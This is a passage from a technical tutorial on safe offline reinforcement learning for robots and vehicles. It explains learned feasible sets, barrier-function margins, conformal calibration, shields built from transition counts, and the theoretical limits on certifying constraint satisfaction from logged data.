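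The stopping rule can shorten that horizon. In the car experiment described below, training ends after five consecutive checks in which the share of accepted states has fallen by no more than 0.5 percentage points over eight rounds. If a distant danger removes only 0.05 percent of states per round, training can end before all the states it affects have been removed.

#### Learning the sets from a log

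In round k, the target for a logged step is 1 if the step had no violation and its next state is in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. The targets are 0 or 1 in every round, so they mark a danger 50 steps away as clearly as one 5 steps away.

A state may have only a few good actions in the log, so the training counts "yes" targets 199 times as heavily as "no" targets. This inflates the classifier's scores, so a state where 10 percent of logged steps succeed scores about 0.96. MoViL therefore converts the scores back into probabilities and adjusts them using a separate part of the log before applying its 10 percent threshold.

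Wrongly removing a state is worse for this procedure than wrongly keeping one. Later rounds can still remove a bad state, but a removed state never returns, and its absence can lead to the removal of the states before it. MoViL therefore keeps a state in the set in round k, whatever the classifier predicts, if at least k consecutive steps without a violation follow it in the log.

When Wang and Zhang removed this protection, the average cost on the eight Bullet tasks rose and the reward fell. Removing the conversion to calibrated probabilities also raised the cost but hardly changed the reward. In a random environment, however, the protection can preserve a mistake. For example, if a car gets across an icy bend by luck, the bend stays protected for as many rounds as the car's recording stays safe.

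The 10 percent threshold also involves a tradeoff. On DroneCircle, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 20 percent reduced both cost and reward. Raising it further to 30 percent reduced reward again but increased cost.

#### What the recovery theorem requires

A second theorem describes what MoViL can recover from a log. Let C be a set of safe states, and let α be the smallest chance, over all states in C, that the behaviour policy takes a step without a violation and stays in C. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are never more than ε₊ too high or ε₋ too low, and let p_min be the threshold for keeping a state. If transitions are deterministic, the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, and

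ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋,

then in every round k the learned set contains all of C and nothing outside Kₖ. It therefore contains no state from which a violation within k steps is unavoidable. Such a state has a true success probability of 0, so its estimate is at most ε₊ and falls below the threshold. With p_min = 0.1 and errors of at most 0.05, the behaviour policy must continue safely at least 15 percent of the time from every state in C.

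An engineer can test whether transitions are deterministic by repeating the same action from a saved simulator state. With only a log, the engineer can rule out determinism if nearly identical steps have clearly different outcomes, but can hardly prove it.

The limit on classifier error is harder to check because it applies to every state in the previous set. Comparing the classifier's predictions with held-out episodes can reveal a bad classifier, but it can't establish that the limit holds for states that aren't in the log.

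The minimum chance α is also hard to estimate from a log of continuous states, because the same state rarely occurs twice. α is easier to guarantee when collecting the data. If the logging controller hands over to a proven backup controller with probability 0.2 at each step, then α is at least 0.2 throughout the region where the backup controller stays safe.

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the set of states, not the finished policy, which relies on a separate network to check its actions.

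#### Comparison with a numerical solution

Wang and Zhang tested the learned sets on a simulated Dubins car, a standard model that can only steer. The log had 200,000 steps, and an independent solver computed the reference on a grid of 91 × 91 positions and 40 headings. They also tested FVI, a method that learns from the car's known equations of motion instead of a log. The results are averages over three training runs, each tested on 60,000 states.

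| Method | Overlap with the reference | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The overlap is the number of states that both the method and the reference classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them classifies as safe. MoViL has the highest overlap, without using the equations of motion. It also has the highest rate of false-safe errors, which matters more for a zero-violation constraint. Some of these errors could come from the reference, whose headings are 9 degrees apart.

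MoViL's overlap passed 99 percent after eight rounds and levelled off after about ten, which fits a task where collisions become unavoidable only about ten steps before they happen. The log also suited the method unusually well. Its steering actions were either random or at the limit, so it contained many examples of the sharpest possible turn, which is often the only way to avoid the obstacle. Ordinary drivers rarely turn that sharply, so a log of their driving could easily fail the condition on α near an obstacle.

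### When more data would help more

Before choosing among these methods, an engineer can train the existing critic on a quarter, half and all of the log, and measure the false-safe rate on the same test states each time. If the rate still falls between half and all of the log, more data of the same kind will probably help. If it has levelled off, the log may lack certain situations, or the training method may be at fault.

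Xue and colleagues restored between 10 and 100 percent of the unsafe data they had removed, to test how PROCO performs when real violations are available. PROCO was much safer than plain FISOR when violations were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, it was still safer but earned less reward. An engineer who can obtain real examples of danger, for instance from a trusted simulator or crash tests, may therefore not need to generate synthetic ones.

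Improving the labels on existing data can take less effort than recording new data. If an operator stopped the robot to prevent a collision, the last state should be labeled unsafe, not as a normal end of the episode. The critic can then learn from every intervention without anyone having to damage a robot to collect unsafe examples.

New data are most useful for rare random outcomes. As with test episodes, it takes 299 examples of an action with a 1 percent crash risk to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one crash. A set of 20 examples will most likely contain no crashes, and a critic trained on it could then reject the action only because of outside knowledge, such as PROCO's written constraint, or a general penalty on rarely tried actions.

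## Correct the threshold and check actions after training

The critic will still have some error after training, but an engineer can allow for it without retraining. One option is a safety margin, which makes the critic's threshold stricter. Another is a check that runs alongside the policy and replaces actions that look unsafe.

### Margins from a known error bound

If a worst-violation critic's error never exceeds ε, a margin of ε prevents false-safe errors but may cause the policy to reject every action. For example, if the only safe action in some state has a true value of −0.5ε, the critic could estimate it as high as 0.5ε, and the policy would reject it. A margin can restore the guarantee for the whole episode only if it leaves at least one acceptable action in every state the policy reaches.

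He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, solve this problem by building some slack into the critic. A control barrier function is a certificate of safety from control engineering. It is at most 0 on a set of safe states, and from each of these states some action leads back into the set. The state-action version scores each action directly, as a critic does. He and colleagues require that in every state of the safe set, some action has a true value of at most −λ. The policy then accepts an action if

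Q̂(s, a) ≤ −λ + ε.

The best action always passes, because its estimate is at most ε above its true value. Any action that passes has a true value of at most −λ + 2ε, which is at most 0 if λ ≥ 2ε. The policy can therefore choose any passing action at every step without leaving the safe set. The slack λ must be at least twice the error because the critic may overestimate the best action by ε and underestimate another by ε.

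The experiment used a simulated pendulum between two elastic walls and three controllers that often broke the limits on angle and speed. A filter replaced each unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. The 551 starting states were all just inside the edge of the safe set, where staying safe is hardest. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation.

| Filter | Controller that imitates a planner | Controller from reinforcement learning | Linear controller |
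|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% |
| Learned critic, no margin | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% |
| Critic trained on stricter limits | 98.7% | 98.7% | 92.9% |
| Critic with slack λ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stricter limits alone helped a lot, but they don't ensure that some action always passes the check. With slack, no episode failed, so the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.54 percent for similar starting states. Because λ was 0.05, the theorem would require the critic's error to be at most 0.025 for every state and action.

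These critics were quadratic in the action, which makes the nearest acceptable action easy to compute. When He and colleagues used an unrestricted neural network with the same slack, the safety rates were only 92.2 to 96.9 percent. They blame the solver, which sometimes returned a poor solution. A filter can therefore fail at run time even if its critic is accurate enough.

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later derived a less conservative margin for barriers that pull the system back towards safety. It assumes that, apart from learning error, some action always reduces the barrier's value to at most β times its current value, where β is below 1. If the barrier is learned from an expert controller, the method tightens the state constraint by 2ε/(1 − β). It also loosens the filter's threshold to ε(1 +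 β)/(1 − β) so that some action always passes.

In the simulated driving task, β was 0.1 and ε was 0.083, so the required margin was about 0.18. With β = 0.9 and the same error, it would be 1.66. The car's speed has to stay between 0 and 1, so no state could meet a constraint tightened by more than 0.5 at both ends.

This result does not apply to critics trained by reinforcement learning on the worst future violation. Without a discount, such a critic has a β of 1, and its learning error could grow without limit, as He and colleagues explain. A discount keeps the error bounded, but even a discounted critic with no learning error can classify a state as safe when a future violation is unavoidable.

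### Why the bound is rarely known

A theorem of this kind needs an error bound that holds for every state and action, including those the log doesn't contain. Measuring the error at any point requires the true value there. In the pendulum test, the known equations of motion supplied true values on a grid of 64,000 points, with 40 values for each of three variables. An offline learner has no such equations. The grid also becomes impossible in larger problems. One navigation task in Sootla and colleagues' experiments has 46 observed variables, so even two values per variable would give about 70 trillion points.

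Extending measurements at individual points to the gaps between them requires a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. He et al. write that this constant is hard to estimate for a neural network, and they doubt that anyone can find a useful one for unknown dynamics. If the true value jumps from −1 to 25 between two nearly identical steering angles, no such constant exists.

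Their own figure of 0.083 comes from checking the theorem's inequalities at all the training samples and then applying a statistical argument. That argument can limit how often the error exceeds 0.083, but not by how much. The network had also been fitted to those samples, so its error elsewhere may well be larger.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that doesn't need a bound on the largest error. It chooses a margin that the error will exceed only rarely. For a worst-violation critic V̂ and a finished policy, the procedure is:

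1. Collect n states that training did not use, drawn in the same way as the states the system will meet.
2. Run the policy from each state and record the worst violation that actually follows, V(s).
3. Score each case by how far the critic underestimated the danger: max(0, V(s) − V̂(s)).
4. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable error level. Call this score q.
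5. From now on, accept a state only if V̂(s) ≤ −q.

With 500 cases and an error level of 1 percent, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 495.99, so the engineer takes the 496th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, the threshold moves from 0 to −0.3, and the critic now rejects a state with an estimate of −0.2.

The method relies on ranks. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order. The probability that it exceeds the 496th smallest of the old scores is therefore at most 5/501, or just under 1 percent. The bound holds however inaccurate the network is, because a worse network produces larger scores and so a larger margin. The only assumption is exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities.

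For an error level of 0.1 percent, 500 cases are not enough, because the margin would have to be the 501st smallest score, which doesn't exist. At least 999 cases are necessary, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest score. At an error level of zero, the margin with n cases would have to be score number n + 1, so no amount of data gives a finite threshold. An engineer could instead use the largest possible error as the margin, which is 26 if values lie between −1 and 25, but the critic would then reject every state. Conformal calibration therefore can't guarantee 100 percent constraint satisfaction.

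The 1 percent is also an average over all possible calibration sets, so the error rate for any one set can be higher or lower. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of that rate. With 500 cases, about 44 percent of calibration sets leave a true error rate above 1 percent, and one in twenty leaves it above 1.8 percent. Setting the threshold at the 499th smallest score instead of the 496th gives about 96 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent.

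In an offline project, the second step is usually the hard one because it requires a simulator or real trials. With only the log, an engineer can calibrate a critic for the behaviour policy, but the resulting margin may be wrong for the new policy.

### SafeFQL

*Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) combines a worst-violation critic with conformal calibration. The method, SafeFQL, trains a policy that produces its action in a single step, without generating candidates and filtering them. While the policy's action fails the critic's test, training lowers the estimated violation without regard to reward. Once the action passes, training raises the reward. An additional term keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour throughout.

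After training, SafeFQL samples states the critic classifies as safe and compares the critic's estimate for each state with the state's value under the finished policy. The lowest estimate among the states that prove unsafe becomes the strictest candidate threshold. The method then tries evenly spaced thresholds between this one and 0. For each, it counts the failures among accepted states and uses a binomial bound to check whether the failure rate meets the target at the chosen confidence.

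SafeFQL samples only accepted states, so its error rate applies to those states. The general procedure uses one error rate for all states, which can understate the rate among accepted ones. Suppose the error exceeds the margin in 10 of 1,000 states, and the critic accepts only 50. If all 10 are among those 50, up to 20 percent of the accepted states are unsafe, although the overall error rate is 1 percent.

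The guarantee assumes that the sampled states are independent and come from the same distribution as the states in use, and that nobody changes the policy afterwards. Two details of the paper also need care:

- The printed theorem bounds the probability that the critic's own estimate is negative, which is already true of nearly every accepted state. The useful bound, on the value under the policy, appears inside the proof.
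- The paper gives two formulas for the error rate. With k failures among N samples, the proof uses (k + 1)/(N + 1). The other formula, k/N, would certify any failure rate, however low, from a single sample without a failure.

An engineer should also test the chosen threshold on fresh states, since the first sample helped to choose it.

Tayal and colleagues calibrated the threshold on six tasks. It stayed at 0 for boat navigation and three of the five robot tasks, and moved to −0.07 for Hopper and −0.04 for Walker2D. Calibration only determines which starting states the guarantee covers and doesn't change the policy's actions, so the violations on the four tasks with a threshold of 0 are the same with and without it. Any benefit must come from excluding some starting states on Hopper and Walker2D. In boat navigation, episodes from 500 starting states had no violations, which puts the upper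 bound on the violation rate at 0.6 percent.

Even a shift of −0.07 is hard to interpret because of how SafeFQL discounts. Its training target is max{h(s), γV(s′)}, and multiplying a negative number by γ moves it closer to 0. In a task without an end, the exact value of a state that can stay safe forever is therefore 0, however far it is from danger. SafeFQL accepts only states with negative estimates, so with an exact critic it would accept none of these states. The negative estimates that make the method work are approximation errors, and the theory doesn't specify how large they should be.

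### Coverage of states and coverage of episodes

SafeFQL applies its threshold once, to the starting state, and each calibration case covers the whole episode that follows. A filter that checks every step, by contrast, can make an error at each one. In the worst case the error probabilities add up, so an error level of 1 percent per step guarantees nothing about an episode of 100 steps. Keeping the worst-case total at 1 percent over 1,000 steps requires a level of 0.001 percent per step, which takes at least 99,999 calibration cases.

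Scoring whole episodes requires much less data. The engineer runs 500 episodes, records the critic's largest underestimate in each, and sets the margin to the 496th smallest of these values. For a new episode from the same source, the critic's underestimate then stays within the margin at every step with a probability of at least 99 percent. The margin is larger than one based on single steps because each score is the largest underestimate in an entire episode.

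Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, calibrate predictions of future states instead of a critic. Their method, ReCORS, learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict where the policy will be after each step. Calibration puts an error band around each prediction. If none of the bands for an episode touches an unsafe state, the method counts its starting state as verified. The certified safety probability is

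(share of starts verified − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where N is the number of starts tested, α the error level for whole trajectories and δ the allowance for having tested only some starts. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 83 percent, even if every start passes. A higher figure would need a smaller α and therefore more calibration data.

The theorem behind this formula also assumes that the error level holds separately for every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states, so the true probability could be somewhat lower if the model's errors are concentrated in the starting states that pass.

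To cover whole trajectories, Ma and colleagues tried dividing the error level among the steps and scoring each trajectory by its worst weighted error, with nearly the same results in most tasks. Dividing the level limits episode length. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1, there are too few scores to apply the formula beyond 100 steps. In a task where a cart balances a pole, ReCORS still gave high certified probabilities at 50 steps, while none of the competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. However, ReCORS collects new data with each version of its policy, so an offline project could use the certificate but not the training method.

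### A new threshold changes which states the policy visits

Engineers calibrate the margin on the states in the calibration set. If they then install a stricter threshold, the system behaves differently and reaches other states, for which the margin may be wrong.

Tabbara and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated car that has to overtake on a two-way road. An ordinary controller drives until the predicted next state looks unsafe, then a learned safe policy takes over. They trained five critics, each with its own safe policy. To calibrate the critics, they drove with the original threshold of 0, took one random state from each of 10,000 trajectories, and ran the safe policy from that state. The table shows the results at an error level of 6 percent.

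| Critic | Margin from calibration | Violations in 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 11 |

Without a filter, 23 of 50 episodes had a violation, so even the worst critic helped. But the critics with the largest margins had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin makes the safe policy take over far from danger, in states where it had little training. They also found that stricter error levels didn't consistently reduce violations. This fits their explanation, though 50 episodes are too few to be sure.

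The order of the table has a simpler possible explanation. The margin is large when the safe policy does much worse than its critic predicts, so a large margin may just be a sign of a bad safe policy, and switching to that policy earlier doesn't make it better. Under either explanation, an engineer who gets an unusually large margin should look for the fault in the critic or the policy before relying on the new threshold.

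Combining all five critics gave 2 violations in 50 episodes, compared with an average of about 4 for the individual critics and 1 for the best. With so few episodes, the upper bound on the combination's violation rate is 12 percent. The combined filter lets the ordinary controller continue if any one critic accepts the next state, so if each critic has an error level of 6 percent, the combination's could be as high as 30 percent. Combining critics does protect against a single bad one, since the filter can hand control to whichever safe policy looks best at each step.

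An engineer can collect new calibration data with the new threshold and repeat the procedure, but each new margin again changes which states the system visits, so the process may never settle. Tabbara and colleagues instead add a second stage, in which they freeze the complete system and run it from fresh starting states. Counting the failures gives the same binomial bound as an ordinary test of the feasibility rate, and this second stage is valid however badly the first one went.

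### Checks that rely on the critic

The most common check at run time is to generate several actions and reject those that fail the critic's test. Tayal and colleagues found that in boat navigation, FISOR needed 16 candidates per step to come close to the safety rate SafeFQL reached with one. Extra candidates also make false-safe errors more likely, so the margin for such a filter should be calculated from the actions it selects, not from random candidates.

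A safety filter can also change the action instead of drawing another. It solves

minimize ‖a − a₀‖² subject to Q̂(s, a) ≤ 0,

where a₀ is the action the policy wanted. If the critic is linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly and reliably. With the quadratic critics in the pendulum test, a similar problem took about 1 millisecond per step, compared with 2 to 3 for an unrestricted network.

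In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2026) use a quadratic program with a barrier function learned entirely from logged demonstrations. Like Zheng and colleagues, they train with an expectile to avoid unseen actions. They report substantially fewer violations than competing methods. This kind of barrier function scores states, so a filter must also predict how each action will change the state. The SafeFQL paper, which shares several authors with *V-OCBF*, cites *V-OCBF* for the warning that a learned model can become the main source of error in such a system.

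Choosing the nearest acceptable action makes the filter especially sensitive to the critic's error, because whenever it intervenes, it picks an action right at the threshold, where even the smallest underestimate of the danger makes the action unsafe. Suppose the policy wants to steer by 10 degrees, and the critic's estimate for an angle a is −2 + 0.5a. Angles up to 4 degrees are acceptable, so the filter returns 4, where the estimate is 0. If the critic underestimates the danger by 0.5, the true value at 4 degrees is +0.5, and the car will eventually hit something. With a margin of 0.5, the filter would have returned 3 degrees, where the true value is 0.

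The action with the lowest estimated cost (0 degrees in this example, with a true value of −1.5) is less vulnerable to small errors, but it gives up more reward and is more vulnerable to large errors for unfamiliar actions. MoViL limits both disadvantages by using this action only when the policy's own action fails the test.

### A shield built from transition counts

None of these filters can catch an action that the critic wrongly rates as clearly safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) presents a check that uses no critic. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the method computes a shield, which is a list of the actions allowed in each state, directly from the log.

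For each state and action, they count how often each next state followed and put an interval around its estimated probability. The half-width of the interval is

√( ln(2/δ′) / 2N ),

where N is the number of times the log contains this action in this state, and δ′ is the total error allowance divided by the number of possible transitions. All the intervals together then contain the true probabilities with the chosen confidence, 90 percent in their experiments. Finally, they assume the worst probabilities within the intervals and compute the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield allows an action if the worst-case chance of failure is below a threshold θ, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

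Suppose a problem has 800 possible transitions, and an action led to a crash in 1 of 100 recorded cases. The half-width is 0.22, so the worst-case crash probability is about 23 percent, and a shield with θ = 0.2 forbids the action. With 10 crashes in 1,000 cases, the half-width falls to 0.07 and the worst-case probability to 8 percent, so the shield allows the action if its other outcomes are safe.

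Unlike a neural network, the shield rejects actions with little data, because their intervals are wide. Missing transitions cause errors in Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget. The shield avoids these errors by requiring the engineer to know in advance which transitions are possible. It also needs a list of the unsafe states and targets. For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, someone would first have to divide these into cells, which introduces another error.

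The theorem doesn't bound the failure rate of a whole episode, because the shield doesn't account for risks the policy has already taken. With θ = 0.01, a policy could take a risk of just under 1 percent at each of 100 steps, and only about 37 percent of episodes would be safe. To limit the total risk, the shield would have to track the risk accumulated so far, much as other methods track a cost budget.

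Galesloot and colleagues added shields to two offline methods and repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. The shielded versions usually earned more reward when the log was small, but the difference mostly disappeared with large logs. On the largest benchmark, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. These results reflect safety only indirectly, through the negative reward for entering an unsafe state. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies almost never had a negative average reward, although with little data many avoided the holes without reaching the goal.

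The guarantee probably didn't apply in much of the Pacman maze. The threshold there was 0.01, and with so many transitions, the interval becomes narrow enough only after roughly 80,000 records of the same action in the same state. Near a ghost, therefore, often no action would pass the shield's check. The good results suggest that ranking actions by their worst case is useful even when none meets the threshold.

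### When no action passes

If a check rejects every action, either the state is infeasible or the check is wrong, but the program still has to act. The methods above handle this case in different ways.

| Check | What it relies on | If the critic underestimates danger | If no action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject candidates (FISOR, FOCAL) | Critic | It can accept unsafe actions | The usual choice is the lowest estimated cost |
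| Nearest acceptable action | Critic or barrier, and for a barrier also a prediction of the next state | It can return an unsafe action at the threshold | The problem has no solution, so the engineer has to relax the constraint |
| Calibrated switch to a safe policy | Critic and measured outcomes | The margin allows for most errors, if the states are similar | The safe policy takes over, even if it is not safe |
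| Shield from intervals | Transition counts, known unsafe states and known possible transitions | No effect | It allows the action closest to the threshold and others nearly as good |

The fallback in the first three rows comes from learned estimates, so it may fail in the same states as the check that triggered it. The fallback in the bottom row doesn't depend on the critic, but both use the same log, so both will be wrong if the floor has become more slippery since the log was recorded.

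An engineer can avoid this by using a separately tested fallback, such as an emergency brake. For a constraint with a positive budget, such a fallback also allows a simple check without a learned critic. Suppose one step uses at most c_max of the budget, and stopping the robot from any state uses at most c_stop. The program lets the policy act only while the remaining budget is at least c_max + c_stop, and stops the robot otherwise. Every permitted step then leaves at least c_stop, so the robot can always stop within the budget.

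Suppose the budget is 10, each step costs at most 1 and stopping costs at most 3. The policy may then act while at least 4 remains. Every episode stays within budget even if the critic is wrong, as long as both maximums are correct and the remaining budget is undiscounted. With a bad critic, the robot may stop before finishing its task. The check can't help with a budget of 0 unless every step is harmless, and it doesn't suit a drone or other aircraft, which can't just stop in mid-air.

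## Decide what finite data allow you to claim

An emergency brake keeps every episode within budget only if stopping never uses more of the budget than the engineer assumed. A log can't prove that assumption, because the worst stop may not be in it. Every safety claim based on a log alone has the same weakness. Better learning can narrow a feasibility gap, but no algorithm can eliminate it with the same data.

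Suppose drivers took a shortcut in 10 of 10,000 logged episodes, and the shortcut ends in a crash 5 percent of the time. The probability that all ten trips end safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A policy that then takes the shortcut every time has a violation rate of 5 percent. A more cautious method could avoid these violations by rejecting any action with only ten examples, if the log also contains a safe and well-recorded route, but it would give up some reward. Better learning can't prevent violations caused by a danger that affects every route and never appears in the log.

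### Two environments and one log

Suppose two warehouses are identical except for one shelf. The shelf is sound in warehouse A, while in warehouse B it collapses onto the robot's only aisle with probability p in each episode, whatever the robot does. A good policy is safe with probability one in A, but no policy can achieve that in B.

A log of N episodes from B contains no collapse with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, that is 37 percent. Logs from B without a collapse have exactly the same distribution as logs from A. A learning method has only the log and its own random numbers to work with, so it can't tell the two warehouses apart. Therefore

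P(method certifies B) ≥ (1 − p)ᴺ × P(method certifies A).

If the method certifies A 95 percent of the time, it wrongly certifies B at least 35 percent of the time.

A million episodes would almost certainly reveal this collapse, but they would miss a one-in-a-million collapse 37 percent of the time. As p approaches 0, the factor (1 − p)ᴺ approaches 1 for any fixed N. A method that wrongly certifies each possible version of B at most 5 percent of the time can therefore certify A at most 5 percent of the time. Ignoring the log and issuing certificates at random 5 percent of the time would work equally well, so data alone can't certify safety with probability one.

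The same argument shows a limit on what a method can learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes two environments with two actions each. At each step, one action has probability p of leading to a goal, and the other has probability p of leading to a bad state. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the learner sees one of these transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. With p = 0.0001, a wrong guess leads to the bad state in about 10 percent of 1,000-step episodes and in every episode that never ends.

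Yang and colleagues prove that this problem affects every requirement without a fixed time limit, even if the learner can sample any state and action. With a fixed time limit, learning from finite data is possible, but the guarantee still allows a small failure probability and a small chance that the data were misleading.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a safety requirement without a time limit can be highly sensitive to errors in the model. In its example, one action keeps the agent safe forever, but an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities makes another action look best, and that action is certain to cause a violation in the true environment. With expected discounted reward, by contrast, a small enough error in the model causes only a small loss.

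### Assumptions that restore a stronger claim

An engineer can make a stronger claim by ruling out warehouse B in advance. If the environment is deterministic, one recording of a safe episode proves that the same actions from the same starting state will always be safe. The assumption of determinism is false if the outcome depends on something the log doesn't record, such as tyre wear or the weight of the load. In continuous problems, the exact starting state also rarely occurs twice.

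Smooth dynamics extend the proof to nearby starting states. Suppose the distance between two robots that take the same actions grows by at most 5 percent per step. If they start 1 mm apart, they are at most 13 cm apart after 100 steps, so a recorded route that stays at least 20 cm from every obstacle is safe for both. After 200 steps the bound is 17 metres, which is too loose to be useful in a warehouse. The argument also doesn't apply when a wheel loses its grip or the robot touches a wall, because the motion is then no longer smooth.

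A known model can make the log unnecessary, because the recursion for the minimal budget needs only a list of the possible transitions and the damage each one does. The shield that Galesloot and colleagues compute also relies on such a list. But the list may omit a transition, such as the collapsing shelf, and the log may never reveal the omission.

Castellano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that every possible transition has a probability of at least μ. This supports a claim that holds with high probability, but μ has to come from outside the log.

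If noise is bounded, a controller can prepare for the worst disturbance. For example, if no gust can push a drone more than 30 cm, the controller can leave a 30 cm margin at every step. But the largest gust in a log is not a safe bound. If the log contains 10,000 independent gusts, the probability that at least one of the next 1,000 will be stronger than all of them is 1,000/11,000, or about 9 percent. A physical limit, such as the top speed of a motor, is better evidence of a bound.

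A known bound on the critic's error justifies a safety margin only if it holds for every state and action. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that learning theory usually bounds only the average error over the data. An average squared error of 0.01 allows an error of 10 on one step in 10,000, and that step could be the one before a crash.

Offline theory most often assumes that the log covers a good policy that meets the constraint. The coefficient C* is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under this policy to its frequency in the log. If a pair makes up 2 percent of the policy's steps but 0.1 percent of the log, C* is at least 20. If the policy uses a pair that the log lacks, C* is infinite.

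Coverage makes it possible to learn the policy, but it doesn't prove that the learned policy satisfies the constraints. Coverage is also hard to check, because how often a new policy visits a state depends on the unknown dynamics. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) assumes a known upper bound on C* and constrains only expected returns.

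### Why coverage is not enough for a neural network

In supervised learning, such as image classification, a method can learn from a reasonable number of examples if the examples cover the inputs and the method's class of functions contains the right answer. Offline reinforcement learning needs more than these two conditions. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists the combinations of assumptions that make it tractable, meaning that the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

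Foster and colleagues show that some problems require an impractical amount of data even when the function class contains the value function of every policy and the data cover every policy. The same case becomes tractable if the data consist of complete episodes from a behaviour policy, which is a good reason to store whole episodes instead of shuffled steps.

The difficulty comes from training a critic on its own estimates. Jiang and Xie cite a result from 1996 that training can diverge even with infinite data, perfect optimization and a one-parameter class that contains the right answer. For example, suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and neither has any cost. The critic estimates θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2, so θ = 0 is exactly right. With equal amounts of data from both states, each round of least-squares fitting replaces θ with

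(6γ/5) θ.

For γ = 0.99, θ grows by 19 percent per round. If it starts at −0.01, the estimated cost of state 1 is about −55 after 50 rounds.

Bellman completeness requires that applying the Bellman update to any value function the network can represent gives another function it can represent. A larger network can represent more value functions, but it may be unable to represent the updates of some of the added functions, so making the network larger can break Bellman completeness.

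With Bellman completeness, Jiang and Xie bound the error in a policy's estimated expected return, and the same mathematics applies to cost. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible discounted total, C the coverage coefficient for the policy, |F| the number of functions in the class, δ the chance of misleading data and n the number of logged steps. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. With C = 10 and ln(|F|/δ) = 20, reducing the bound to 1 takes about 20 billion steps, ignoring the constant. Real tasks may need far fewer, but the formula can't certify a small error from an ordinary log.

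### Zero violation of an average constraint

Some theorems guarantee zero violation from offline data. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) presents one for problems with finitely many states and actions. Its method, DPDL, penalizes constraint violations and adjusts the penalty and the policy together. It also limits how much more often a state-action pair can occur under the policy than in the log.

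DPDL aims for slightly less cost than the constraint allows, which leaves room for estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the resulting policy meets the constraint exactly, and its reward is within about ε of the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes

m C* / ( φ² (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

samples. Here m is the smaller of |S||A| and |S| plus the number of constraints, and φ measures slack. Some policy must satisfy every constraint with at least φ/(1 − γ) to spare. With 100 states, one constraint, C* = 10, φ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula gives about a billion samples.

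Chen and colleagues also prove that the slack is necessary. Without it, for every algorithm there is a problem on which the expected violation shrinks no faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so it never reaches zero.

"Zero violation" in this theorem means only that the expected discounted cost stays within the limit, so individual episodes can still exceed it. The probability 1 − δ is the chance that the data lead to a policy that meets this limit in expectation, and it does not measure how often that policy's episodes stay within the limit.

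The theorem doesn't apply when the budget is 0, because no policy can have an expected cost below 0, which leaves no slack. It therefore provides no almost-sure guarantee at that budget, even though the average constraint and the almost-sure constraint are equivalent there.

### A certificate that can decline to answer

A chance constraint matches what a feasibility rate measures more closely than an average constraint does. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) certifies a chance constraint by computing a table of the probability of exceeding the budget from each combination of state, remaining budget and time. The method rounds budgets down and costs up, so rounding can't make a policy look safer than it is.

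The transition probabilities are unknown, so the method draws n samples of every state-action pair and keeps all probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the samples. It then fills in the table using the worst of these probabilities at each step. The same samples cover every policy at once, so the method can choose a policy after seeing the data without invalidating the certificate.

A next state that never appeared in the samples still receives a worst-case probability of up to 1 − e^(−κ), where

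κ = [ (k − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(|S||A|/ζ) ] / n.

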